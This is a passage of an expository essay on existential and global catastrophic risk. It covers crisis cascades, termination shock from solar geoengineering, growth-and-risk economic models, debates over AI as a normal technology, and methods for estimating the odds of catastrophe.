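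In this research, a crisis begins when a sudden trigger hits a system in which stress has built up slowly. Before 2008, banks spent years buying opaque securities based on overpriced houses, and many banks depended on one another's solvency. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers then set off a worldwide financial crisis. A sounder system might have absorbed the failure of one bank.

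Crises in different systems can share a cause. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted supplies of both energy and food. Shared causes make joint failures much more common than they would be if each system failed independently. Suppose two grain regions each lose their harvest one year in ten. If the failures are independent, both regions fail together one year in a hundred. But if half of each region's failures come from a weather pattern that hits both, they fail together about one year in nineteen, and a planner who looked at each region separately would store far too little grain.

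In a domino effect, one crisis sets off another in a different system. A warming climate pushes animals into new places, where they meet people more often, and a virus that spreads from them to people can start a pandemic. The pandemic can then close factories and ports.

Feedback occurs when one crisis causes a second that worsens the first. Suppose an economic slump does 10 units of damage, and each unit causes half a unit of political disorder, which in turn causes half as much new economic damage. Total economic damage is then 10 + 2.5 + 0.625 and so on, or about 13. If each link passes on nine-tenths of the damage instead of half, the same shock does about 53 units of damage, about four times as much.

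Links can also protect people. A country with a failed harvest can import grain, and scientists in one country can send a vaccine to another. Cutting connections would stop some failures from spreading, but it would also leave each country to face disasters alone. The case for spare capacity, such as grain stores and backup power, is therefore stronger than the case for isolation.

### Cooling the planet with particles

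A technology that worked as intended could still create a dangerous dependence. In stratospheric aerosol injection, high-flying aircraft would release particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. The particles would reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have cooled the Earth in this way, and in 2006 Crutzen, who had helped to name the Anthropocene, argued that scientists should study the method.

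The particles would offset warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. They fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If a large programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had offset would arrive quickly, which is called termination shock. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026) describes a simulated programme that begins in 2035 and holds warming at 1.5 °C. If it stops for good after some decades, temperatures rise in about ten years towards the level they would have reached without it.

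Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, worked out how large a programme would have to be before stopping it became dangerous. In climate models, about half of the eventual warming arrives in the first decade after a sudden stop. Suddenly stopping a programme that cooled the planet by 0.4 °C would therefore add about 0.2 °C over ten years, roughly the fastest warming expected if the world cuts its emissions steeply. Stopping one that offset 1.5 °C of warming would add about 0.75 °C in the first decade, on top of any warming already under way. To keep the added warming to 0.2 °C per decade, its operators would have to phase it out over 75 years.

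A world that relied on such a programme would have to avoid any long, worldwide breakdown for as long as the programme lasted. If a war or an economic collapse stopped the flights, survivors would face the fastest warming in human history just when they had lost the trade, science and government that could help them adapt. In a world without the programme, the same collapse would leave the climate changing at about its previous pace. The programme would therefore make many people's survival depend on political stability. Even a small annual risk adds up. If the annual chance of a breakdown bad enough to stop the flights everywhere for years were 0.1 percent, the chance over a century would be about 10 percent. At 0.5 percent a year, it would be about 39 percent.

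### How easily the flights could resume

Parker and Irvine think that termination shock is much less likely than most earlier writers assumed. It would require a large amount of cooling, a sudden stop, and an interruption lasting many months. About 92 percent of the particles would still be in place after one month, and more than half after eight, so there would be time to repair the system or bring in a backup. A later study that SRM360 cites found that a one-year interruption would lose a fifth of the cooling, which would return soon after flights resumed.

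They also found that a poorer world could still afford the flights. Assuming a cost of $50 billion in the first year, they calculated that the economy would have to shrink by more than 90 percent before the cost exceeded 1 percent of the remaining output of the twenty largest economies. China or the United States could pay alone, within the same limit, after losing 70 percent of its output. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 percent.

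These figures suggest that an ordinary depression or a regional war would not end the programme. They are less reassuring about a nuclear war, because the programme needs more than money. A government that had lost 70 percent of its economy might have no working airfields, or might need all its fuel to move food. Parker and Irvine accept that a worldwide catastrophe could stop the flights even if people wanted them to continue. They also acknowledge that societies sometimes neglect obvious precautions, as New Orleans did before Hurricane Katrina.

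The backups that make the programme safer also make it harder to end. If several powers can fly the aircraft, no single country can stop the cooling, including a poor country whose rains failed because of the particles. If that country demanded an end to the programme, the threat of rapid warming would give everyone else a reason to refuse. Parker and Irvine recognise that this could contribute to lock-in.

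### Whether the cooling would be worth the dependence

Termination shock would return the world to roughly the temperature it would have had without the cooling, only much faster. But if governments treat the cooling as a reason to keep burning fossil fuels, the hidden warming will keep growing, so the shock would be larger and would leave the world hotter than if the cooling had never begun. This is the symbolic safety that Liu and his co-authors warn about.

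*Climate Change, Geoengineering and Existential Risk* says in its abstract that the environmental existential risk from climate change is arguably about 1 percent, that a programme of putting particles into the stratosphere could eliminate it, and that the dangers of stopping the programme are overstated. Whether the programme would reduce existential risk overall depends on numbers nobody knows. As a rough calculation, suppose that if a worldwide breakdown stopped the programme, the rapid warming that followed would add 5 percentage points to the chance of an existential catastrophe. The programme would then remove one percentage point of existential risk but add half a point if the chance of a breakdown over the century is 10 percent, or about two points if it is 39 percent.

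In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) also could not determine whether the particles would be worse than the warming. They thought it imprudent to rely heavily on the particles for now and saw many dangers in large, uncoordinated use. That is sensible, because a small programme can still be stopped.

Pressure to use solar geoengineering is likely to grow. According to Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management*, the UN Environment Programme expects warming to peak between 2.2 and 3.6 °C this century. In November 2026, the UN climate conference in Antalya closed without agreeing on its main decision. Two days later, the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reported research finding that international law weighs against using the technology. Campaigners for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement want governments to rule it out.

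Others are preparing to use geoengineering. Researchers, advocates and funders met behind closed doors in Iceland, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The Planetary Security Initiative's *From a climate tool to an instrument of power* (2026) summarises a French report that describes growing investment and the influence of private actors. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) finds that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic edge while governance lags behind. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers European policymakers four scenarios set in 2036 for testing their plans.

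This rivalry matters because Parker and Irvine's resilient system depends on powerful countries agreeing to the programme and keeping backups. Research reported in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) found that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature, which makes reckless deployment less of a worry. But if cost or lack of skill is holding them back, fewer countries could restart the flights after a disaster, and the programme would depend even more on peace among a few great powers.

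### Prediction and the problem of too many causes

The claim that vulnerability matters holds up well for ordinary disasters. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people by most estimates. Six weeks later, an earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy and killed about 500 people. Chile had strict building codes, which Haiti lacked. Exposure also differed, since the Haitian earthquake struck close to the capital.

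Researchers who study polycrisis have made few testable predictions. After a bad decade, it is easy to say that a pandemic caused inflation and that inflation affected an election. A fair test would require researchers to specify the causal links in advance and count how often the second crisis did not follow the first.

A related complaint is that almost anything can count as a risk factor. Liu and his co-authors list greeting customs, shared diets and computer chips among their examples, and a government cannot treat them all as urgent. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, tried to shorten the list for the UN's disaster-risk office. They asked experts which of 302 recognised hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe, and used 254 responses to choose the ten with the highest agreement. For international armed conflict, 26 respondents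 said yes and none said no, while flash floods split them 38 to 39. The ten also include pandemics, nuclear winter and disruption of infrastructure. Respondents added climate change and AI as amplifiers of other hazards.

The survey shows that experts don't think everything escalates, but its ranking is a poor guide to priorities. It ranks hazards by agreement, which measures neither how likely a hazard is nor how much harm it would do. A hazard that all five respondents said could escalate would outrank one where fifty said so and five disagreed. The top ten included harmful algal blooms but not asteroids. The common traits that Stauffer and colleagues found are more useful. Hazards that escalate tend to spread by themselves, cross from one sector to another and overwhelm responders. Covid-19 did all three and, by their figures, killed between 6 and 20 million people, far below the tenth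 of humanity they use as a threshold for global catastrophe.

### Whether a cascade could kill everyone

Extinction requires deaths everywhere, including on remote islands and in places that barely trade. But a chain of crises tends to weaken as it goes on, because it breaks the connections that spread the harm. When flights stop, for example, a new virus travels more slowly. Some places also lack those connections to begin with, such as a village that grows its own food and doesn't depend on a supply chain. Most cascades would therefore stop well short of extinction, even if they killed a great many people.

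The best reply is that a second shock could come from outside the network. Parker and Irvine discuss an argument by Seth Baum and his colleagues that termination shock could create a "double catastrophe". A nuclear war or pandemic would first kill most people and ground the aircraft. The few survivors, dependent on local harvests, would then face rapid warming, which would affect them even if trade had stopped. After a nuclear war, soot might keep the climate cold for several years before the warming began. Parker and Irvine agree that this deserves research, but note that losing modern farming or medicine would also make any global disaster worse.

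The argument shows that extinction is possible, but only if the first disaster leaves few survivors, the warming makes farming impossible in every refuge, and nobody can move to cooler land in time. Humans already live in both Siberia and the Sahara, so the last two conditions are hard to meet. A collapse from which people never fully recover is easier to imagine, and that would also be an existential catastrophe. Past societies usually rebuilt, but they had a stable climate and neighbours who had not collapsed.

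## The view that growth and adaptation reduce the danger

Chile's building codes saved lives in the 2010 earthquake because engineers had based them on lessons from earlier earthquakes and the country could afford to follow them. Optimists about technology generalise from cases like this. They think people become safer by gaining knowledge and wealth, and that a society that slowed down for safety's sake would lose the means to protect itself.

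### Knowledge as protection

The physicist David Deutsch gives the most general version of this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can do anything the laws of physics allow once they know how, so every evil comes from a lack of knowledge. New problems will always appear, but people can solve them. He therefore distrusts plans to make a society safe by preventing change, since a static society has to meet new dangers with old knowledge. He also rejects forecasts like Martin Rees's even odds that civilization will survive the century, because the outcome depends on discoveries that nobody can predict. But for the same reason, nobody can predict that the discoveries will come in time.

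In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker reports that over about a century Americans became 96 percent less likely to die in a car crash and 99 percent less likely to die in a plane crash. Engineers, regulators and insurers achieved this by studying one accident after another. He also notes that the number of nuclear weapons has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986. He worries that constant talk of doom persuades people that nothing can help.

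Political freedom matters to this argument because people can't fix errors they aren't allowed to mention. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who judged institutions by how well they let people remove bad rulers and policies without violence. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. In 1975 an accident at a reactor near Leningrad revealed design flaws that Soviet officials hid from the operators of similar reactors, including the one that exploded at Chernobyl eleven years later. Freedom helps less when a policy harms people who live abroad or in the future, because they cannot vote against it.

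Ecomodernists apply the same optimism to the Anthropocene. In *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), eighteen writers and scientists argued that people could use their growing powers to make a "good, or even great, Anthropocene". They wanted intensive farming, dense cities and nuclear power, so that people could live well while taking less from nature. Farming offers some support for this view, since the world's cereal harvest has more than tripled since 1961 while the land under cereals has grown by less than a fifth. But much of that gain came from fertiliser, which helped push nitrogen and phosphorus past their planetary boundary. The two boundaries that humanity has not crossed, for ozone and aerosols, are also the two where conditions have improved, and in both cases governments restricted particular pollutants. Wealth and new technology made those restrictions affordable, but would not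 have been enough on their own.

### Antidotes in the urn

The competition essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* responds to Bostrom by arguing that whether a technology is a black ball in his urn depends on which technologies people already have. A cheap way to make pathogens might devastate a world without good vaccines but not a world that could produce them quickly. There might be defenses even against easily made nuclear weapons, such as blast-resistant buildings or vehicles that let people live far apart.

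If every dangerous invention has a defense, faster progress can be safer. Suppose a tool for making pathogens arrives thirty years before the defense against it, and each year in between brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over the whole gap is about 26 percent. If all research went twice as fast, the gap would shrink to fifteen years and the chance to about 14 percent.

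Covid-19 shows that even a short gap of this kind can be deadly. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and in December regulators authorised the first vaccine tested in a large trial. No earlier generation could have developed a vaccine so fast, but more than a million people had already died, and a deadlier virus could have killed far more in those eleven months.

The weak point in the essay's argument is its claim that each black ball almost certainly has an antidote among the white ones. The essay infers this from its estimate that people have made hundreds of millions of inventions without drawing a black ball. The inference doesn't follow, because a million harmless inventions may include nothing that protects against a particular weapon. After eighty years of trying, no government has a reliable defence against a large missile attack.

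The essay argues more convincingly against Bostrom's remedy, a world government that watches everyone. It points out that states caused the disasters that have come closest to his threshold, the death of 15 percent of humanity. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world government would have reasons to crush dissent, block inventions that might shift power, and develop dangerous weapons for its own use. It might also fail to solve problems that it could solve, since existing governments often subsidise the pollution they could tax. The essay does accept more modest measures, such as agreements and monitoring to restrain nuclear weapons.

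### A model of growth and risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned the idea that wealth buys safety into an economic model. In its main version, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is

δ = δ̄ × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

- δ is the yearly risk, and δ̄ is a constant that sets its overall scale.
- A is the level of technology, which also fixes the most that people could consume.
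- x is the share of that maximum that they do consume, from 0 to 1. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky methods.
- α measures how steeply risk rises with technology.
- β measures how steeply risk falls when people consume a smaller share.

The model's simulation sets α at 1 and β at 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the risk if x stays the same, while halving x cuts the risk to a quarter. So a society whose technology had doubled could keep its old standard of living, put all the extra output into safety, and face half its old risk.

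A planner in the model decides whether to do that by weighing present consumption against the value of survival. When society is poor, extra consumption improves lives a great deal, so the planner accepts risky technologies as they arrive. As society grows richer, extra consumption adds less and a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future, so the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed a similar path as countries developed.

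Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation begins in 1949, with technology growing at 2 percent a year. In the simulation, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe caused by humanity is now about 0.1 percent, and it rises for roughly another 25 years before declining. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance, from today, of never suffering such a catastrophe. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs to produce the present risk and the date of the peak.

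### When slowing down adds risk

In this model, the risk comes from living with dangerous technologies, so getting through the dangerous levels quickly reduces the total risk. A sudden jump of ten years' progress today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Slowing technological growth to 1 percent a year from now on would have a larger effect. Humanity would spend twice as long at every level, and its chance of survival would fall from 65 percent to about 42 percent. It would probably fall further, because a planner who expects a poorer future has less reason to protect it. If technology stopped at today's level, the risk would stay at 0.1 percent a year forever and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

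Over the next hundred years, however, stopping would be safer in the simulation, with a total risk of about 10 percent compared with about 13 percent under continued growth. The growing society's advantage would appear only after more than two centuries. The argument for growth should therefore appeal more to people who care about the very distant future, as Ord does, than to people who worry mainly about their grandchildren.

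### What the result needs

The result requires safety to be affordable, meaning that β is larger than α in the formula. Otherwise people could keep risk from rising only by letting their consumption fall towards zero. Extra consumption must also lose its value quickly as people get richer. Economists measure how quickly with a number called γ, and in the model humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1. This is a reasonable assumption because many economic estimates are above 1.

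A more doubtful assumption is that the danger comes from having a technology rather than from inventing it. If each new experiment is a single gamble, as in Russian roulette, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and never doing them avoids it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of faster growth is then ambiguous. In the abstract of a later version (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Growth faster than that rate would still add to the danger.

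For growth to reduce the danger, all technologies must also speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of survival drops to zero. An AI boom that sped up pathogen design but not vaccine approval would be such a case.

The model's largest assumption is that a single planner sets policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop people from investing in safety as the model predicts. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of the model, argued that fear of conquest can drive states to build dangerous technology however rich they become. The nuclear powers are far richer than in 1950 and are still modernising their arsenals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing down lowers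 the total risk only if policy fails badly enough, for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth, but they do not show that policy won't fail that badly. They do not argue against regulation, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### Jones's gamble

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses similar assumptions about consumption but reaches a more cautious conclusion. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction for every year of use. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer. In his model, people should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

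With γ at 1, people should stop after 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has run a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, after running a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the risk were 2 percent a year, they should never start, whether γ is 1 or 2.

Jones also calculated the largest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting in exchange for different benefits:

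| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small gamble, because people who already live well gain little from more consumption. Longer lives can justify a larger one, because the deaths that medical advances prevent can be weighed directly against the risk of dying. Jonas would have refused all of these gambles. Jones notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people would disagree.

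The two models differ mainly in what happens if people refuse the new technology. In Jones's model they live as before, with no existential risk, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's they remain exposed to the dangerous technologies they already have. Jones's assumption suits a risk that only a new AI would create, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's suits a world that already has nuclear weapons and might use new knowledge to make them less dangerous.

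### AI as a normal technology

Jones assumes that AI could transform the economy within a few years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change that gives people time to adapt. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. A new AI method has little effect until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around them. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics because factory owners had to redesign their factories first. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

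Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to demand proof of reliability before they trust AI with important decisions. They also think markets and regulators can punish recklessness. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. They concede that social media was different, because tracing a social harm to a particular product is much harder than tracing a crash to a car. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so the essay has little bearing on the races between states that worried Herz and Bostrom.

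They would prioritise resilience to misuse over restrictions on AI. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely more on spam filters and secure browsers than on the model's refusal. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

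The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, argues that governments probably could not keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands for long. It contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. Its basic techniques are public, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Enforcing a ban would require ever wider controls over what people may publish and build, and one cheaper training method could still defeat it. A delay of a few months could be useful, but mainly for strengthening defences.

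### The forecast in 2026

Their economic forecast held up fairly well through spring 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), and Narayanan and Kapoor report that he agreed with them about slow effects on jobs. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable.

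AI systems improved much faster than the economy changed. By late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan and three colleagues had examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents built an operating system for $916. They criticised Google for withholding the code and the thousands of lines of instructions, but accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. This doesn't contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast, which allowed for sudden improvements in AI methods, but it means that gradual change depends more on slow adoption.

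Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in May 2026 that slow adoption gives little protection against misuse, because attackers do not have to go through the process that makes organisations slow to adopt a technology. Defenders such as hospitals often do, because they have to find money and staff and test each repair while keeping their machines running.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk during the transition, and they blame the American government for investing too little in resilience. Their preferred policy therefore depends on government action that they think has been inadequate so far. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without making its goals safe.

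### Errors that nobody survives

Nearly all the optimists' evidence comes from mistakes that people survived and could study. Investigators can learn from a plane crash and change the next plane, but nobody could do the same after an extinction. A long safe record is also weak evidence of future safety. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* borrows Nassim Taleb's example of a turkey that grows more confident each time the farmer feeds it, until it is killed for Thanksgiving. By the essay's own figures, a record of perhaps a billion inventions without a catastrophe is still consistent with a 0.007 percent chance of disaster for every 100,000 new ones. If people made 3 billion inventions a year by 2200, as the essay imagines, a risk of that size would give humanity only about a 12 percent chance of surviving a single year.

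One reply, based on Deutsch's account of knowledge, is that the turkey predicts from past meals without understanding why the farm feeds it. People can find errors by criticising an explanation before they act on it, as the Manhattan Project's scientists did when they calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They can also learn from small failures, by testing a reactor at low power or trying an AI system on unimportant tasks first.

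Adaptation works best for dangers that also occur on a small scale. It works less well when the first serious failure could kill everyone, because people then have only theory to rely on. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb relied on a theory that was wrong. They survived to correct it, but a comparable mistake about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere would have left nobody to do so.

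Optimists answer that halting research would also be risky, because it would leave today's nuclear weapons in place, along with the knowledge of how to build more. The risk would be small if nature were the only threat, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year.

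## How likely the catastrophes are, and how anyone could know

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a natural risk of less than one in 870,000 a year, or at most about one in 8,700 per century. Ord's figure for all existential risks this century is one in six, more than a thousand times higher. Most of that gap reflects the difference between natural and human-made dangers, but the two numbers also rest on different evidence. The natural estimate is based on how long humans and their relatives have survived, while Ord's is his considered judgement, since nobody has a long record of civilisations with nuclear weapons or advanced AI. Researchers estimate the likelihood of events that have never happened by counting similar past disasters, modelling the steps that would lead to a new one, surveying experts, or holding forecasting tournaments.

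### Counting past disasters

Natural hazards leave traces that geologists and astronomers can count. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND report for the US government, estimate that a supereruption, which throws out roughly 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, happens about once every 15,000 years. That is a chance of about 0.7 percent per century. An asteroid or comet 3 kilometres across, large enough to devastate the whole world, strikes about once in 10 million years, a chance of one in 100,000 per century. The odds of extinction are lower, because some people would probably survive either event.

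The length of human survival puts an upper limit on the combined risk of extinction from all natural causes. The genus *Homo*, which includes modern humans and their extinct relatives, has existed for about two million years. If its yearly risk of extinction had been one in 870,000, it would have had about a 10 percent chance of lasting that long. A much higher risk would have made its survival very unlikely.

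Counting past events is a poor way to estimate the probability of anything new. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Eighty years without nuclear war had a 45 percent chance of happening if the annual risk was 1 percent, and a 92 percent chance if it was 0.1 percent. The record is consistent with both rates, but over the next century the higher rate gives a 63 percent chance of nuclear war and the lower one about 10 percent.

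### The record that survivors see

Humanity's survival can make past extinction risks look lower than they were, because nobody can find a record of their own extinction. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, long enough for some twenty supereruptions. If each had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had only a 12 percent chance of surviving all twenty. Among a thousand planets with the same eruptions and the same risk, about 120 would still have people, all of whom would find a record of twenty eruptions and no extinction. People on planets where eruptions were harmless would find the same record. Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named this bias "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

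Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that humans could not have observed their own extinction. In a story by the philosopher John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, humanity's survival is some evidence that volcanic eruptions are mostly harmless, because survival is more likely if they are. Critics of the comparison reply that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas no scientist existed 300,000 years ago to observe whether humanity would survive.

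Researchers can partly avoid this dispute by using evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. Craters on the Moon show how often large objects strike, and fossils of other mammals show how long a species usually lasts. The bias is also weaker for disasters that leave many survivors, as most nuclear wars would. Eighty years without a nuclear war are therefore real evidence about how likely one is, though too short a period to establish the rate.

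### Following the chain of causes

Where the record is short, researchers can break a catastrophe into steps and estimate how likely each one is. For a nuclear war to cause extinction, a large war would have to start and its soot would have to ruin harvests around the world. The last step is demanding because, as *Extinction of the human species* points out, any survivors would also have to be unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

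The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Uncertainty about each step therefore compounds. If each of three steps could have a probability anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, the product could range from one in a million to one in a thousand. The method also covers only the routes that somebody has thought of. An analyst who considered the effects of soot from a war, but forgot that the war might also release a pathogen from a damaged laboratory, would get too low a figure.

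Congress ordered the RAND assessment in 2022. Under the U.S. Code, it must include expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next thirty years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. Willis and colleagues gave likelihoods only where they thought the evidence allowed it:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | City-sized damage about every 100 years, country-sized every 100,000, global every 10 million | Traces of past impacts; observations of objects near the Earth |
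| Supervolcano | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; weaker on when, where and with what global effects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 percent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Warming of 2 °C likely; more than 4 °C under 1 percent | Good near-term temperature predictions; uncertain tipping points |
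| Severe pandemic | No single figure; human behaviour raises it | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues thought the risk from volcanoes and space objects would stay level or fall over the next decade, while the other risks appeared to be rising. They did not rank all six by probability because they would have had little confidence in any estimate for new or poorly understood dangers, even one from a structured survey of experts. They also thought the hazards arise in such different ways that a single list of numbers would have obscured more than it clarified.

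Willis and colleagues described how each disaster could unfold and where someone could interrupt it. To prepare for a severe solar storm, for example, a country could harden its power grid, switch parts of it off when a warning came, and keep spare transformers and food. It can identify these measures without knowing how likely the storm is. They had low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe leads to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction. They warned that low confidence means only that the current understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low.

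Their caution is reasonable, and a range from negligible to 80 percent is little help. But a government that doesn't write down estimates still makes them implicitly through its spending, because an agency that spends nothing on a hazard has treated its probability as close to zero.

### Ord's judgements

Ord did write his estimates down. In 2020 he gave these chances of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

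| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord warned that the true figures could easily be three times higher or lower than his estimates. These estimates depend partly on judgement, even where the geological evidence is good. Given a 0.7 percent chance of a supereruption per century, his estimate of one in 10,000 implies that about one in seventy supereruptions would cause an existential catastrophe, a proportion that no record can confirm.

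His total of one in six also assumes that people will respond to the danger. Without a serious response, he thought the risk might be about one in three. His estimates shaped later debate, but they are one person's and predate the AI systems that most current arguments are about.

### The 2022 tournament

A tournament can collect estimates from many people and make those people defend their numbers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether those who were more accurate on short-term questions tended to hold particular views about the long term.

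Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This encourages careful thought but could also reward participants for agreeing on a wrong answer.

The median forecasts for the period to 2100, which the organisers published in 2023, were far apart. For AI and nuclear war, the experts in this table are specialists in those subjects:

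| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus, but *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it did not. The experts may also have been an unusual group. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People who already fear a danger are also more likely to make a career of studying it.

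Small probabilities are also hard to express. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing the odds of some other rare events. Trained forecasters are probably more consistent, but the result is a reason not to read much into the difference between 0.4 percent and, say, 0.2 percent.

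In the spring of 2023 the organisers tried again with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an AI-driven existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1 percent. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, so much of their disagreement was about how soon things might go wrong. Over that period, the worried group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, to a wider set of very bad outcomes that included extinction and a large fall in population.

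### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a three-year study of threats to health up to 2100. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission had no historical record from which to model extinction, so it used the tournament's 2022 figures of 0.4 and 3 percent.

The commission listed 17 threats and gave two of them "extinction potential": nuclear conflict followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, lists the other fifteen:

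- air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, climate change, conventional armed conflict and natural pandemics
- childhood malnutrition, high alcohol use, high blood pressure, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing
- income inequality, low educational attainment and the collapse of international aid for health

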